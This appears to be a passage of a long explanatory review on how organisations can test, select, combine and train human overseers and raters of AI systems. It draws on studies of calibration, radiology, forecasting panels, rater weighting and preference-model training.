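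Caplin and colleagues measured each person's accuracy and calibration on the photographs shown without AI help. They counted people as well calibrated if their average confidence matched their accuracy, such as being 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time. Most people were overconfident. Their average confidence when working alone was 10.6 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

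The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from about 65.5%. People with low accuracy and good calibration gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people did worse on photographs that the AI judged correctly because they followed it too rarely, while underconfident people followed it too often and did worse on those it judged incorrectly. Even with help, 68% of participants were less accurate than the AI alone.

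An organisation choosing an overseer should look for the best final performance, not the largest gain. The table, rearranged from Caplin and colleagues' estimates, shows the difference in accuracy in each setting, in percentage points, between people who differ by one standard deviation in one trait and are alike in the other two. The trait in the last row is the score on a short test of abstract reasoning.

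| Trait | Working alone | Working with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | +3.6 | +1.8 |
| Calibration | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| General reasoning | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Calibration made almost no difference when people worked alone, but it mattered nearly as much as accuracy when they had the AI. A test that counts only correct answers would not measure calibration. Solo accuracy still helped people when they had the AI, but, as in ChatBench, only about half as much as when they worked alone.

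The AI also narrowed the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles by 34%. Caplin and colleagues calculated that the gap would have narrowed by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the least accurate people also tended to be the worst calibrated. This calculation assumes that correcting people's confidence would give them the same gains that well-calibrated people had, which the experiment did not test.

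### Radiologists

Guessing ages takes no training, so the results might not apply to experts. Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. According to Caplin and colleagues' summary, the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists considered the predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own judgement.

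Individual effects can differ widely even when the average effect is zero. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same experiment on 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 types of finding. It measured error as the gap between a radiologist's estimated probability and an expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI, one radiologist's average error fell by 1.4 points, while another's rose by 1.3.

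Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to try to predict how AI assistance would affect each radiologist. When they split the radiologists by actual gain, average error fell by 0.47 points in one group and rose by 0.36 in the other. When they split them by the gain predicted from the three characteristics, error fell by 0.07 points in the group predicted to gain more and by 0.09 in the group predicted to gain less. Employers often use similar credentials to choose overseers.

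Radiologists' error without the AI didn't reliably predict who would gain from using it either. Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on different patients. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but false relationship appeared, in which the weakest radiologists seemed to gain the most. A radiologist who does badly on a set of X-rays by chance will look unskilled, and will also seem to improve with the AI even if it has no effect. Any organisation that compares candidates' scores before and after they get AI help risks the same mistake.

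Radiologists who had lower error when working alone also tended to have lower error with the AI, so an organisation that can't test people with the system would do better to pick those with the most solo skill. But nothing reliably predicted who would gain from the AI, so Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to it directly, on patients like those they will see at work.

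Martin (2026), one of Caplin's co-authors, returned to the data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* to check the calibration result, using all 227 radiologists for whom data were available. Accuracy alone was only weakly related to gains from the AI. But among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 percentage points less. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. More accurate radiologists had less to gain but also tended to be better calibrated, so the two effects had partly cancelled out.

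These effects are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points, but they are not very robust. Neither was statistically significant when Martin restricted the analysis to the 140 radiologists on a list supplied with Yu and colleagues' code. The calibration effect also lost significance with two other measures of confidence. The evidence that calibration helps people work with an AI is therefore weaker for experts than for the online participants.

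Radiologists in real hospitals also differ in how they use AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% to 12% by the second year. The way a person responds to an AI may therefore change a lot after an organisation has tested them, although a lower rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean better diagnoses.

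### Newer models and other kinds of work

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, are far weaker than current models, and nobody seems to have repeated Riedl and Weidmann's measurement with a newer one. The closest comparison is *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), in which people solved puzzles from the board games Connect Four and Othello with an assistant based on GPT-5.5, then solved similar puzzles alone. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while people who asked it directly for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22).

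These correlations don't show whether solo and collaborative ability are separate. Li and colleagues gave the assistant the best next move, so participants could do well by asking for the move and copying it. The solo puzzles came second, so the solo scores also reflect how much people learned while using the assistant. The researchers also excluded people who called themselves skilled players, which reduced the variation in solo ability.

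Traits found in one group may also fail to predict results in another. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) describes a method for identifying behavioural traits from people's conversations with AI. On StudyChat, a collection of students' chats, ten such traits explained an additional 13.6% of the variation in outcomes in one semester, but 5.5% in the next, which was not statistically significant.

More capable models also make collaborative ability harder to measure. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a test of AI use, point out that someone with no skill can paste a question into a chatbot and submit its reply. They call the success rate of the best such shortcut the question's AI floor, c. If F is the chance that a person has the skill the question is meant to test, the chance of a correct answer is

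c + (1 − c)F

With a floor of 50%, a question of suitable difficulty provides only a third as much information about the person as it would without a floor, so a test needs three times as many questions. If the AI always gets a question right, everyone can answer it correctly, so it provides no information about the person. Peh and colleagues note that research such as Riedl and Weidmann's didn't screen out questions that the AI could answer alone.

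Riedl and Weidmann predict that collaborative skill will matter more as AI improves, because they found that it had a larger benefit on questions the AI usually got right. Their measure complicates this prediction, since it expresses the benefit in units of ability rather than correct answers. An extra half unit raises a 50% chance of a correct answer to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. Even a large advantage in collaborative skill therefore adds few correct answers on questions that an AI nearly always gets right. Greater collaborative skill would mainly help on harder tasks, where nobody has yet measured how closely it is related to solo skill.

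Oversight also requires abilities that ChatBench didn't measure. Its participants chose what to ask, worked on one question at a time and answered only nine with the AI. An auditor has to stay alert for rare exceptions, and a person approving actions has to weigh the harm of a mistake against the drawbacks of delay. The AI in ChatBench was also cooperative, and someone who is good at getting useful answers from such an AI may not be equally good at noticing when an AI's answers conceal something.

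## How can tests pick good overseers and good panels?

A team member's marginal contribution is the team's result with that person minus its result without them. In the fact-checking example, candidate B's marginal contribution was four correct verdicts per 100 claims, and candidate A's was zero. Organisations should select for marginal contribution, so they need a way to measure it.

### Measuring one person's effect on many teams

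Economists have worked out how to measure marginal contributions in human teams. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, first tested people alone on three kinds of problem: memorising words, pictures and stories, finding the maximum of an unknown function, and completing patterns of shapes. The same people then came to a laboratory twice and worked in up to four randomly chosen teams of three, which solved new versions of the same problems. The analysis covered 255 people and 343 teams, and had three steps:

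1. Predict each team's score on each task from its members' solo scores on that task.
2. Subtract the prediction from the team's actual score, and average the differences over the three tasks.
3. For each person, average the results of step 2 over all their teams.

The repeated random assignment is essential because a single team might beat its prediction thanks to one member or to how the three happened to get on. If someone's teams keep beating their predictions even as the partners change, that person is probably the reason.

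Some people consistently raised their teams' results. Someone one standard deviation above average on this measure added 0.13 standard deviations to their team's score beyond what solo skill predicted, about 65% as much as one standard deviation of solo skill added. Scores on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes weakly predicted who these people were (a correlation of 0.16), but IQ, education, gender and personality didn't.

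The study shows that good team players exist, but its individual scores are too noisy for hiring. Suppose that luck and teammates typically move a team's adjusted score by 0.5 standard deviations. An average over four teams then has a standard error of 0.25, about twice the 0.13 that separates a good team player from an average one. Reducing the standard error to 0.13 would take about 15 teams per person. Weidmann and Deming also used the scores to predict how teams would do on a fourth task, code-breaking. The relationship was positive but could have been due to chance (p = 0.185).

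Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) extended the method to managers by repeatedly assigning them to different teams at random. A manager's position is closer to an overseer's, but the teams still consisted of people.

### A test for one overseer

Marginal contribution is easier to measure when the partner is an AI. The organisation can run the AI alone on every test item, which gives the team's result without the person. Every candidate has the same partner, so the organisation doesn't need to reshuffle teams. It only has to assign the items at random, so that no candidate gets an easier set.

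If the person makes the final decision, they can help by correcting the AI's errors and do harm by overruling its correct answers:

contribution = (AI's error rate × share of errors corrected) − (AI's accuracy × share of correct answers spoiled)

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of items, and two candidates, C and D, work with it.

| | AI errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Contribution at work | Accuracy on a test where the AI is wrong half the time |
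|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 2% | +2.2 points | 69% |
| D | 60% | 6% | +0.6 points | 77% |

D does better on the test, but C contributes more at work, where AI errors are rarer. The organisation therefore has to know how often the AI is wrong both in the test and at work, and score overseers separately on the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong. It also has to decide how much harm each kind of mistake does. If letting an AI error through does more than 1.8 times as much harm as changing a correct answer to a wrong one, D is the better choice.

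A single accuracy score can also hide changes in how people use an AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included unsafe plans by AI agents and signs of deception. When raters saw three possible answers suggested by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the accuracy of their most common answer barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong on its own, and rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the change.

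Good test items are hard to find because they need reliable answers and the AI has to get some of them wrong. The same researchers reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept eight. They often rejected a benchmark because AI models already got nearly everything right.

If AI errors are rare, the organisation can add extra ones to the test and correct for this when calculating the contribution. But people who expect every second item to be wrong will probably look harder than people who expect one in a hundred. At least part of the test should therefore use the error rate that overseers will see at work.

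### How many items a test needs

Small tests can identify people who do a lot of harm or a lot of good, but they can't rank similar candidates. If C and D each answered 200 items, 20 of which the AI got wrong, C would score higher than D only about 75% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,200 items each.

Existing oversight studies collect far fewer ratings per person. In their first round, Jain and colleagues used at most 28 from each participant. This is enough to compare AI systems with groups of people, but it leaves a standard error of about 8 percentage points on one person's accuracy. An organisation can collect more data after hiring by mixing items with known answers into overseers' normal work. It should also use new items to estimate how much the people it chose contribute, because the top scorers in any test are partly lucky.

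When the AI changes, the organisation can reuse people's old verdicts if they gave them without seeing the AI's. It can then run the new AI on the same items and recalculate each person's contribution. If people saw the old AI's answers, the organisation needs to test them again, because they might have judged differently after seeing the new AI's answers.

### Panels in which the best answer counts

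Organisations often use several overseers at once. A good test for choosing a panel depends on how the panel combines its members' work.

Suppose three auditors search separately for a security flaw in a program written by an AI, and anyone can easily confirm a flaw once someone finds it. The panel then does as well as its best member. A steady auditor always scores 5, while an erratic one scores 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3.

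| Panel | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| Three steady | 5.00 |
| Two steady, one erratic | 6.50 |
| One steady, two erratic | 7.55 |
| Three erratic | 6.57 |

Three erratic auditors do better than three steady ones because there is a 65.7% chance that at least one of the erratic auditors scores 10. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015) proved in *Team Performance with Test Scores* that, in such cases, a panel of k people chosen by their individual average scores can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible result.

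They proposed a test of potential instead. For a panel of k people, each candidate's score is their expected best result in k independent attempts. A steady auditor scores 5 on this test and an erratic one scores 6.57, so the test selects three erratic auditors, who together achieve 87% of what the best panel would.

Kleinberg and Raghu proved that a panel chosen by the potential test achieves at least about a thirtieth of the best possible result, however large the panel. That guarantee is weak, but choosing by average score guarantees no fixed minimum. A second test, which averages only the top 1/k of a person's performances, guarantees about a sixteenth. No test of individuals can guarantee more than eight ninths.

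An organisation can do better by building the panel one person at a time, always adding whoever would most improve the panel so far. In the example, it would start with a steady auditor and then add two erratic ones, which gives the best panel. Kleinberg and Raghu proved that this method always finds the best panel if each candidate either achieves one particular score or gets nothing, and if their successes are independent. But real auditors may all find the same easy flaws, which makes adding another one less valuable.

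### When no test of individuals works

Sometimes a panel's value depends on how much its members cover together. Suppose each field has 11 topics, and each specialist knows 10 of the topics in their own field. Ten specialists in the same field cover at most 11 topics together, while ten from different fields cover 100.

Kleinberg and Raghu proved that no test of individuals can reliably choose a good panel in such cases. For any test, there is some pool of candidates in which the ten top scorers all come from one field, even though ten people from different fields are available. The test gives each person a fixed score, which can't reflect what the other panel members know. They proved a similar result for teams whose performance depends on which pairs of people work well together.

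These proofs don't rule out testing a single overseer with a known AI, because the rest of the team is already fixed. But an organisation choosing several people has to consider which combinations work. If the raters judge separately and a formula combines their verdicts, the organisation can compare panels without assembling them. It can collect everyone's verdicts on the same items once, then calculate how every possible panel would have done.

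### Panels that average their estimates

Many panels average their members' estimates. Averaging reduces errors that differ between people, but not errors they share. If n people each have an error variance of v, and each pair has an error covariance of c, the variance of the average's error is

c + (v − c)/n

Covariance measures how much two people's errors move together. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (2012), Lamberson and Page used it to work out which types of people a group should contain. Suppose type 1 people have an error variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with each other, while type 2 people have a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.2.

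| Panel size | Error variance, all type 1 | Error variance, all type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Type 1 is better for panels of one or two people, and type 2 is better for panels of three or more. If we tested people only on their own, we would choose type 1 for every panel.

A panel can also mix the two types. Lamberson and Page found that the majority should be the more accurate type in small groups, but the type whose members' errors covary least in large ones. If the errors of a type 1 and a type 2 person have a covariance of 0.1, the best very large panel is 80% type 2 and 20% type 1, with an error variance of 0.18.

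AI models can share errors in the same way. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, versus about 0.41 between people and a model. Someone who could always tell which of two answers was right would have reached 78% to 79% accuracy with a panel of people and a model, but only 75% with the two models. Replacing people with a second AI would therefore have lost useful information, even though nobody can choose perfectly between the answers.

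### Weighting people by what they contribute

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, chose and weighted forecasters by their marginal contributions. A forecaster's contribution is the score of the group's average forecast with them minus its score without them, averaged over past events. Budescu and Chen scored each forecast from 0 to 100 by how close its probabilities were to what happened. A forecaster who says 50% for every yes-or-no event scores 75.

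Someone with a poor solo score can still raise a panel's score. Suppose four forecasters give each of five events a 90% chance, and four of the events happen. Each forecaster scores 83, and so does their average forecast. A fifth forecaster gives a 40% chance to the four events that happen and 0% to the one that doesn't. This person scores only 71, but adding them raises the average forecast's score to 86, because they were right about the event that everyone else got wrong.

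Budescu and Chen's method discards everyone with a negative contribution and weights the rest by how much they contribute. They tested it on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten. The simple average scored 83.7 and the contribution-weighted average 88.3. Weighting the same people by their own past scores gave only 77.4. About 60% of the gain came from choosing whom to include and the rest from the weights. The contribution-weighted average beat the simple average on 71 of 90 new events.

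They then applied the method to professional forecasts of European inflation. Of the 76 forecasters who made at least ten forecasts, 15 improved the group's forecast even though they scored worse alone than someone who gave every range of inflation the same probability. The six top contributors together scored better than the whole group (62.6 compared with 57.9). The method barely helped with forecasts of economic growth, probably because the forecasters had little knowledge to extract. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later used contribution weights in a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

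The method should work for raters too, as long as enough of their items have known answers. It fixes the weights before the next question arrives, unlike the rule by Barnett and colleagues, which chooses a rater for each question.

### Does diversity beat ability?

A 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page makes a stronger claim, that a diverse group of weaker problem solvers beats a group of the best ones. The paper contains a simulation and a theorem, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that neither supports the claim.

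In the simulation, searchers look for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle. Each searcher has three step lengths between 1 and 20, tries them in turn, and moves whenever a step leads to a higher point. A team of ten searchers picked at random did better than a team of the ten best searchers.

Thompson reproduced this result and gave an example that helps explain it. In it, the ten best searchers had only ten different step lengths, and three of them had the same three lengths in a different order. The ten random searchers had 19 of the 20 possible lengths. A team gets stuck only when none of its members' steps leads higher, so the random team got stuck less easily.

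The theorem assumes that all the searchers together always find the highest point, that no single searcher always does, and that extra copies of the same searcher add nothing. These assumptions almost immediately imply that a group containing every kind of searcher beats a group of copies of the best one. But the proof requires a huge pool with many identical copies of each searcher. Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, although Page had advised employers choosing 200 people from thousands to "seek out difference".

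Thompson also tested groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than a typical random group, so Thompson attributed the original result to randomness. But the measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats a searcher with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, although both try the same steps. The test therefore doesn't rule out that useful differences matter.

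The dispute continued. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation, and argues that researchers need to be clearer about what it is and how to measure it. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but considers the point about randomness valuable. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) found that the simulation's result depends on how random the landscape is.

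Diversity therefore doesn't always matter more than ability. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that earlier research had found diversity more important for estimating quantities, and ability more important for hard technical problems. An organisation choosing a panel should look for people who make different errors on the task itself. Differences in background may be a sign that people make different errors, but the organisation still needs to measure whether they do.

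### Weighting raters by confidence

A rater's confidence can also help determine how much weight to give an answer. In its agenda, UK AISI raises the open question of whether developers could improve alignment by giving less weight to answers that raters are unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated. It also leaves open whether it would help to pool confidence-weighted answers or let raters discuss their preferences first.

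For a yes-or-no question with independent raters and two answers that are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the vote is right. A vote with a 90% chance of being right gets a weight of 2.2, and one with a 60% chance gets 0.4, so one 90% rater should outvote two 60% raters. A simple majority of these three people would be right 79% of the time, while the weighted vote would be right 90% of the time.

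Confidence weighting can do harm if people misjudge how reliable they are. A rater who claims to be 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time would outvote two raters who are each right 70% of the time and report 70% confidence. Yet when those two agree with each other and disagree with the first rater, they would be right 78% of the time. The organisation can prevent this by using test items to measure how often each rater is right at each level of confidence, and basing the weights on that.

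Training methods have started to use such weights. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and gives less weight to comparisons on which raters disagree. This reduces noise but could discard information about how close two outputs are in quality. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found that a model learned more from fewer comparisons if the rater was confident about them. However, that rater was a weak AI model, and people's confidence may be less informative.

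Using confidence to choose between people and an AI has not worked well so far on safety tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested several methods for this in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of assistance. Even with the best method for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than the better of the people alone and the AI alone.

### What screening by agreement discards

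Most organisations select raters before they have any data on their contributions, often by how closely the candidates' ratings match the researchers' own. This favours candidates who make the same mistakes as the researchers.

Suppose researchers label 100 claims as true or false and get 90 right. Candidate E is right on 84 of those 90 and on none of the other 10. Candidate F is right on 78 of the 90 and on 7 of the other 10.

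| | Claims judged correctly | Agreement with the researchers | Researchers' errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 84 | 94% | 0 |
| F | 85 | 81% | 7 |

With a cutoff of 85%, the organisation would reject F, who is slightly more accurate and the only one who could correct the researchers. It could avoid this by having someone with better evidence check a sample of the disagreements before rejecting anyone.

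Some raters disagree only because they use a rating scale differently. One person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5. *PEBS* (2026) estimates how each rater uses the scale and adjusts for it, so a developer can keep these raters. When there are no known answers, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests using raters' inconsistency as a sign that their stated preferences may not be valid. But this check would miss a rater who is consistently wrong.

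### Which steps people have tried on AI overseers

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from other kinds of work.

| Step | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|
| Screening raters by agreement with researchers | Training of language models |
| Majority votes among raters | Fact-checking of AI answers and other oversight tasks |
| Separate scores for items the AI gets right and wrong | Oversight tasks, but to compare groups and types of assistance, not to select people |
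| Choosing between people and an AI by confidence | Oversight tasks, with gains in fact-checking but little elsewhere |
| Measuring individuals both alone and with an AI | Multiple-choice questions, guessing ages and radiology |
| Repeated random assignment to teams | Human teams and their managers |
| Contribution weights | Forecasting |
| Weighting people's answers by their stated confidence | An open question for AI training, according to UK AISI |
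| Testing for potential, or choosing a panel by error covariance | Mathematical models |

Nobody seems to have selected overseers by marginal contribution and checked whether they did better than overseers selected by solo skill. An organisation with many raters could test all its candidates both ways, fill a random half of its posts by each method, and compare the two groups' joint performance with the AI on new items.

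## Can people be trained to be more informative overseers?

Once an organisation has chosen its overseers, it could train them to express their judgements in the form a learning algorithm expects, to recognise where a particular AI goes wrong, or to resist confident but false answers. There is fairly good evidence that people can learn to express their judgements differently, mixed evidence that they can learn where an AI fails, and little evidence that training protects them from confident errors. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests given immediately after training.

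### What a comparison means

A rater who compares two finished answers only has to decide which is better. Comparing two parts of a longer task is more ambiguous, because people can judge what has happened so far or where it is likely to lead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied three preference models, which are assumptions about what people judge in such comparisons:

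- partial return, the reward collected so far
- regret, how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available
- change in expected return, the reward collected so far plus any change in how much more there is to expect

Suppose a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. Path A picks up three coins in three moves, for a score of 0, but ends where the van can earn at most 42 more. Path B starts from the same place and scores −3, but ends two moves from the destination, where the van can earn 48 more. Path A is 3 points better by partial return, but B is 3 points better by regret, because the van can finish with 45 points after B and at most 42 after A.

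With β = 1, a rater who judges by partial return picks A 95% of the time, and one who judges by regret picks B 95% of the time. If the raters keep choosing B, an algorithm that models them as judging by partial return will infer that they dislike coins.

Regret and change in expected return always agree when nothing depends on chance. Otherwise, regret measures the quality of the decision, while change in expected return also includes luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a poor decision, but the win raises the expected return.

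### Teaching raters a rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game like this one, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. They tried several ways of moving people's choices towards partial return or regret:

- **Showing the quantity.** Raters saw each path's partial return or regret, but nobody told them to use it. This only shows what is possible, since in real work nobody knows the rewards needed to calculate these numbers.
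- **Training.** Raters practised calculating the quantity, saw a worked example of how to use it, and compared 12 pairs with feedback. They then compared 50 new pairs without feedback.
- **Training, then a new game.** Raters had the same training but then compared paths in a space game with different rewards.
- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", raters answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

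The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

| Method | People per group | Partial return: control group | Partial return: after the method | Regret: control group | Regret: after the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
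| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Raters trained in regret found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to work out the quantity they were taught, so the researchers suspect the training tired them. These raters also had less room to improve, because untrained people already tended to judge by regret.

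Changing the question can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to get people to judge by change in expected return instead moved their answers significantly towards regret.

The training groups were small, and the statistical tests treated answers from the same person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. In the main training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. Trained raters also answered a question that named the quantity they had learned (for example, which path had the highest "score so far"), so some of the effect may have come from the wording.

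### Does the AI learn more from trained raters?

Raters who follow a rule more closely are useful only if the AI learns better rewards from their answers. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned rewards from each group's answers and checked how well a van would do if it pursued those rewards. They counted its performance as near-optimal if it closed at least 90% of the gap between random driving and the best possible driving.

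Most of the methods led to near-optimal driving more often. Regret training did so even in the new game, where it hadn't made people's choices match the rule more often. The main exception was training people in partial return in the original game. The AI learned worse rewards from them than from untrained raters.

The choice of pairs seems to have been at least partly responsible. In most pairs, both paths had the same number of moves. Adding a constant to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so these comparisons can't reveal the constant. But the constant affects how the van should drive, because if every move seems to earn a point instead of losing one, the van does best to keep driving forever. The learned rewards improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early. So even trained raters need questions that can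 reveal what the algorithm has to learn.

Training also took time. People who had no training in a rule finished in about half the time, so the researchers paid them $3.75 instead of $7.50. The researchers compared the methods using equal numbers of answers, but in a single session the same money would have bought twice as many answers from untrained raters. Training is better value if raters stay for months, provided that they remember what they learned, which the study didn't test.

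Most current language model training uses comparisons of single responses, for which the preference models largely coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to matter more when raters judge AI systems over many steps.

### Does training change what people report about their values?

Training raters to follow a rule may stop them from reporting what they actually want. The researchers asked trained raters how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). In the original game, the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. In the new game, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. Raters agreed less with partial return, even though it was the rule that transferred better.

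Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aren't trying to change people's underlying reward function, only how people use it to choose between options. If the rater and the algorithm follow the same rule, the algorithm can infer the rewards from the choices. They also considered whether the training had just taught people the game's rewards better. If it had, one group's answers should have fitted both rules best, but no group's did.

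This reply is reasonable for the game, but the experiment can't show whether it holds for people's own values. The researchers gave everyone the same rewards, so they knew which answers were correct and could give feedback. Someone training raters on real AI outputs would have to decide which answers were correct, and could pass on their own values through the feedback. Raters could avoid this by learning the rule in a game and then applying it to real work, but only if the training transfers, and training in regret didn't transfer.

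Untrained people's answers don't perfectly reflect their values either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed an AI would learn from them. Adapting the algorithm to the raters may be safer where possible. In the control groups, people's choices already matched regret more often than partial return, so people would have to change less to fit an algorithm that assumes regret.

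### Teaching people to choose better examples

People who teach an AI by demonstration also have to choose what to demonstrate. Ho and colleagues found that people adapt their behaviour when teaching, but an earlier experiment suggests that they rarely choose the most informative examples without help.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, asked 80 people to teach a simulated robot which routes to take across a map. Participants chose only where each demonstration started, and the program drew the best route from there, so differences in how well participants could plan routes themselves couldn't affect the results.

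Suppose crossing dark ground uses ten times as much energy as crossing light ground. A demonstration that starts beside the goal reveals almost nothing about this difference. The most informative demonstration starts where a short dark route and a long light route are almost equally good, because the robot's choice then shows how much worse the dark ground is. Comparisons between nearly equal options are informative for the same reason.

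Half of the participants were advised, based on this idea, to show the robot all types of ground and to start where the alternative routes were also good. The table shows how many people chose the best possible demonstrations and the average share of possible reward weights that remained consistent with the demonstrations.

| Task | Best choice, no advice | Best choice, with advice | Weights left, no advice | Weights left, with advice | Weights left by the best demonstrations |
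|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types of ground cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark ground costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equally valuable goals | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| One goal worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

With advice, 17 of 40 people found the best demonstrations, compared with 5 of 40 without it. The reduction in remaining weights was statistically significant only in the second task. Even with advice, most people taught much less than they could have. Some assumed that the longest route would be the most informative, and others started too close to the goal.

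The same advice improved the average result in all four tasks, so the benefit wasn't specific to one map. But each person did only one task, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could apply the lesson to another task or remember it later.

### Learning where an AI fails

Before people start working with an AI, onboarding teaches them when to rely on it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes an early method that uses nine carefully chosen examples. For each one, participants answered or deferred to the AI, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two similar cases. They then wrote a sentence about when to defer in future. Only half described the AI's strengths and weaknesses correctly, and they did significantly better than the others.

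Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore automated the descriptions. Their method has four steps:

1. Record people's answers without the AI, and when they rely on it if they have it.
2. Find groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more, or less, than they do.
3. Have a language model describe each group in words, using similar cases outside the group to make the description more precise.
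4. Teach people the descriptions with examples and feedback.

They tested onboarding on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI | People with the AI after onboarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 79.0% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 72.9% | 52.8% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

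Onboarding significantly improved performance on the traffic-light task but not on the question-answering task. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already showed when its answers were uncertain, and that the AI was so much better than people at answering the questions that onboarding could add little.

Training can also raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how to check for this, with an experiment that varied how an AI presented its advice. The AI was right 75% of the time. For every additional 10 percentage points of correct advice that people followed, they also followed about 8.8 points more of the wrong advice. This change raises accuracy by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8.8 = 5.3 points, even though people are hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. With an AI that is right only 40% of the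 time, the same change would lower accuracy by 1.3 points.

The gain on traffic lights must have come from people choosing better when to use the AI, or looking at the images more carefully. They did choose the AI's answer on about 9 more images in every hundred after onboarding, but the AI and unaided people were almost equally accurate, so choosing its answer on 9 random images would have changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A simpler form of onboarding raised accuracy to 80.4%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance, so it isn't clear how much the specific lessons mattered.

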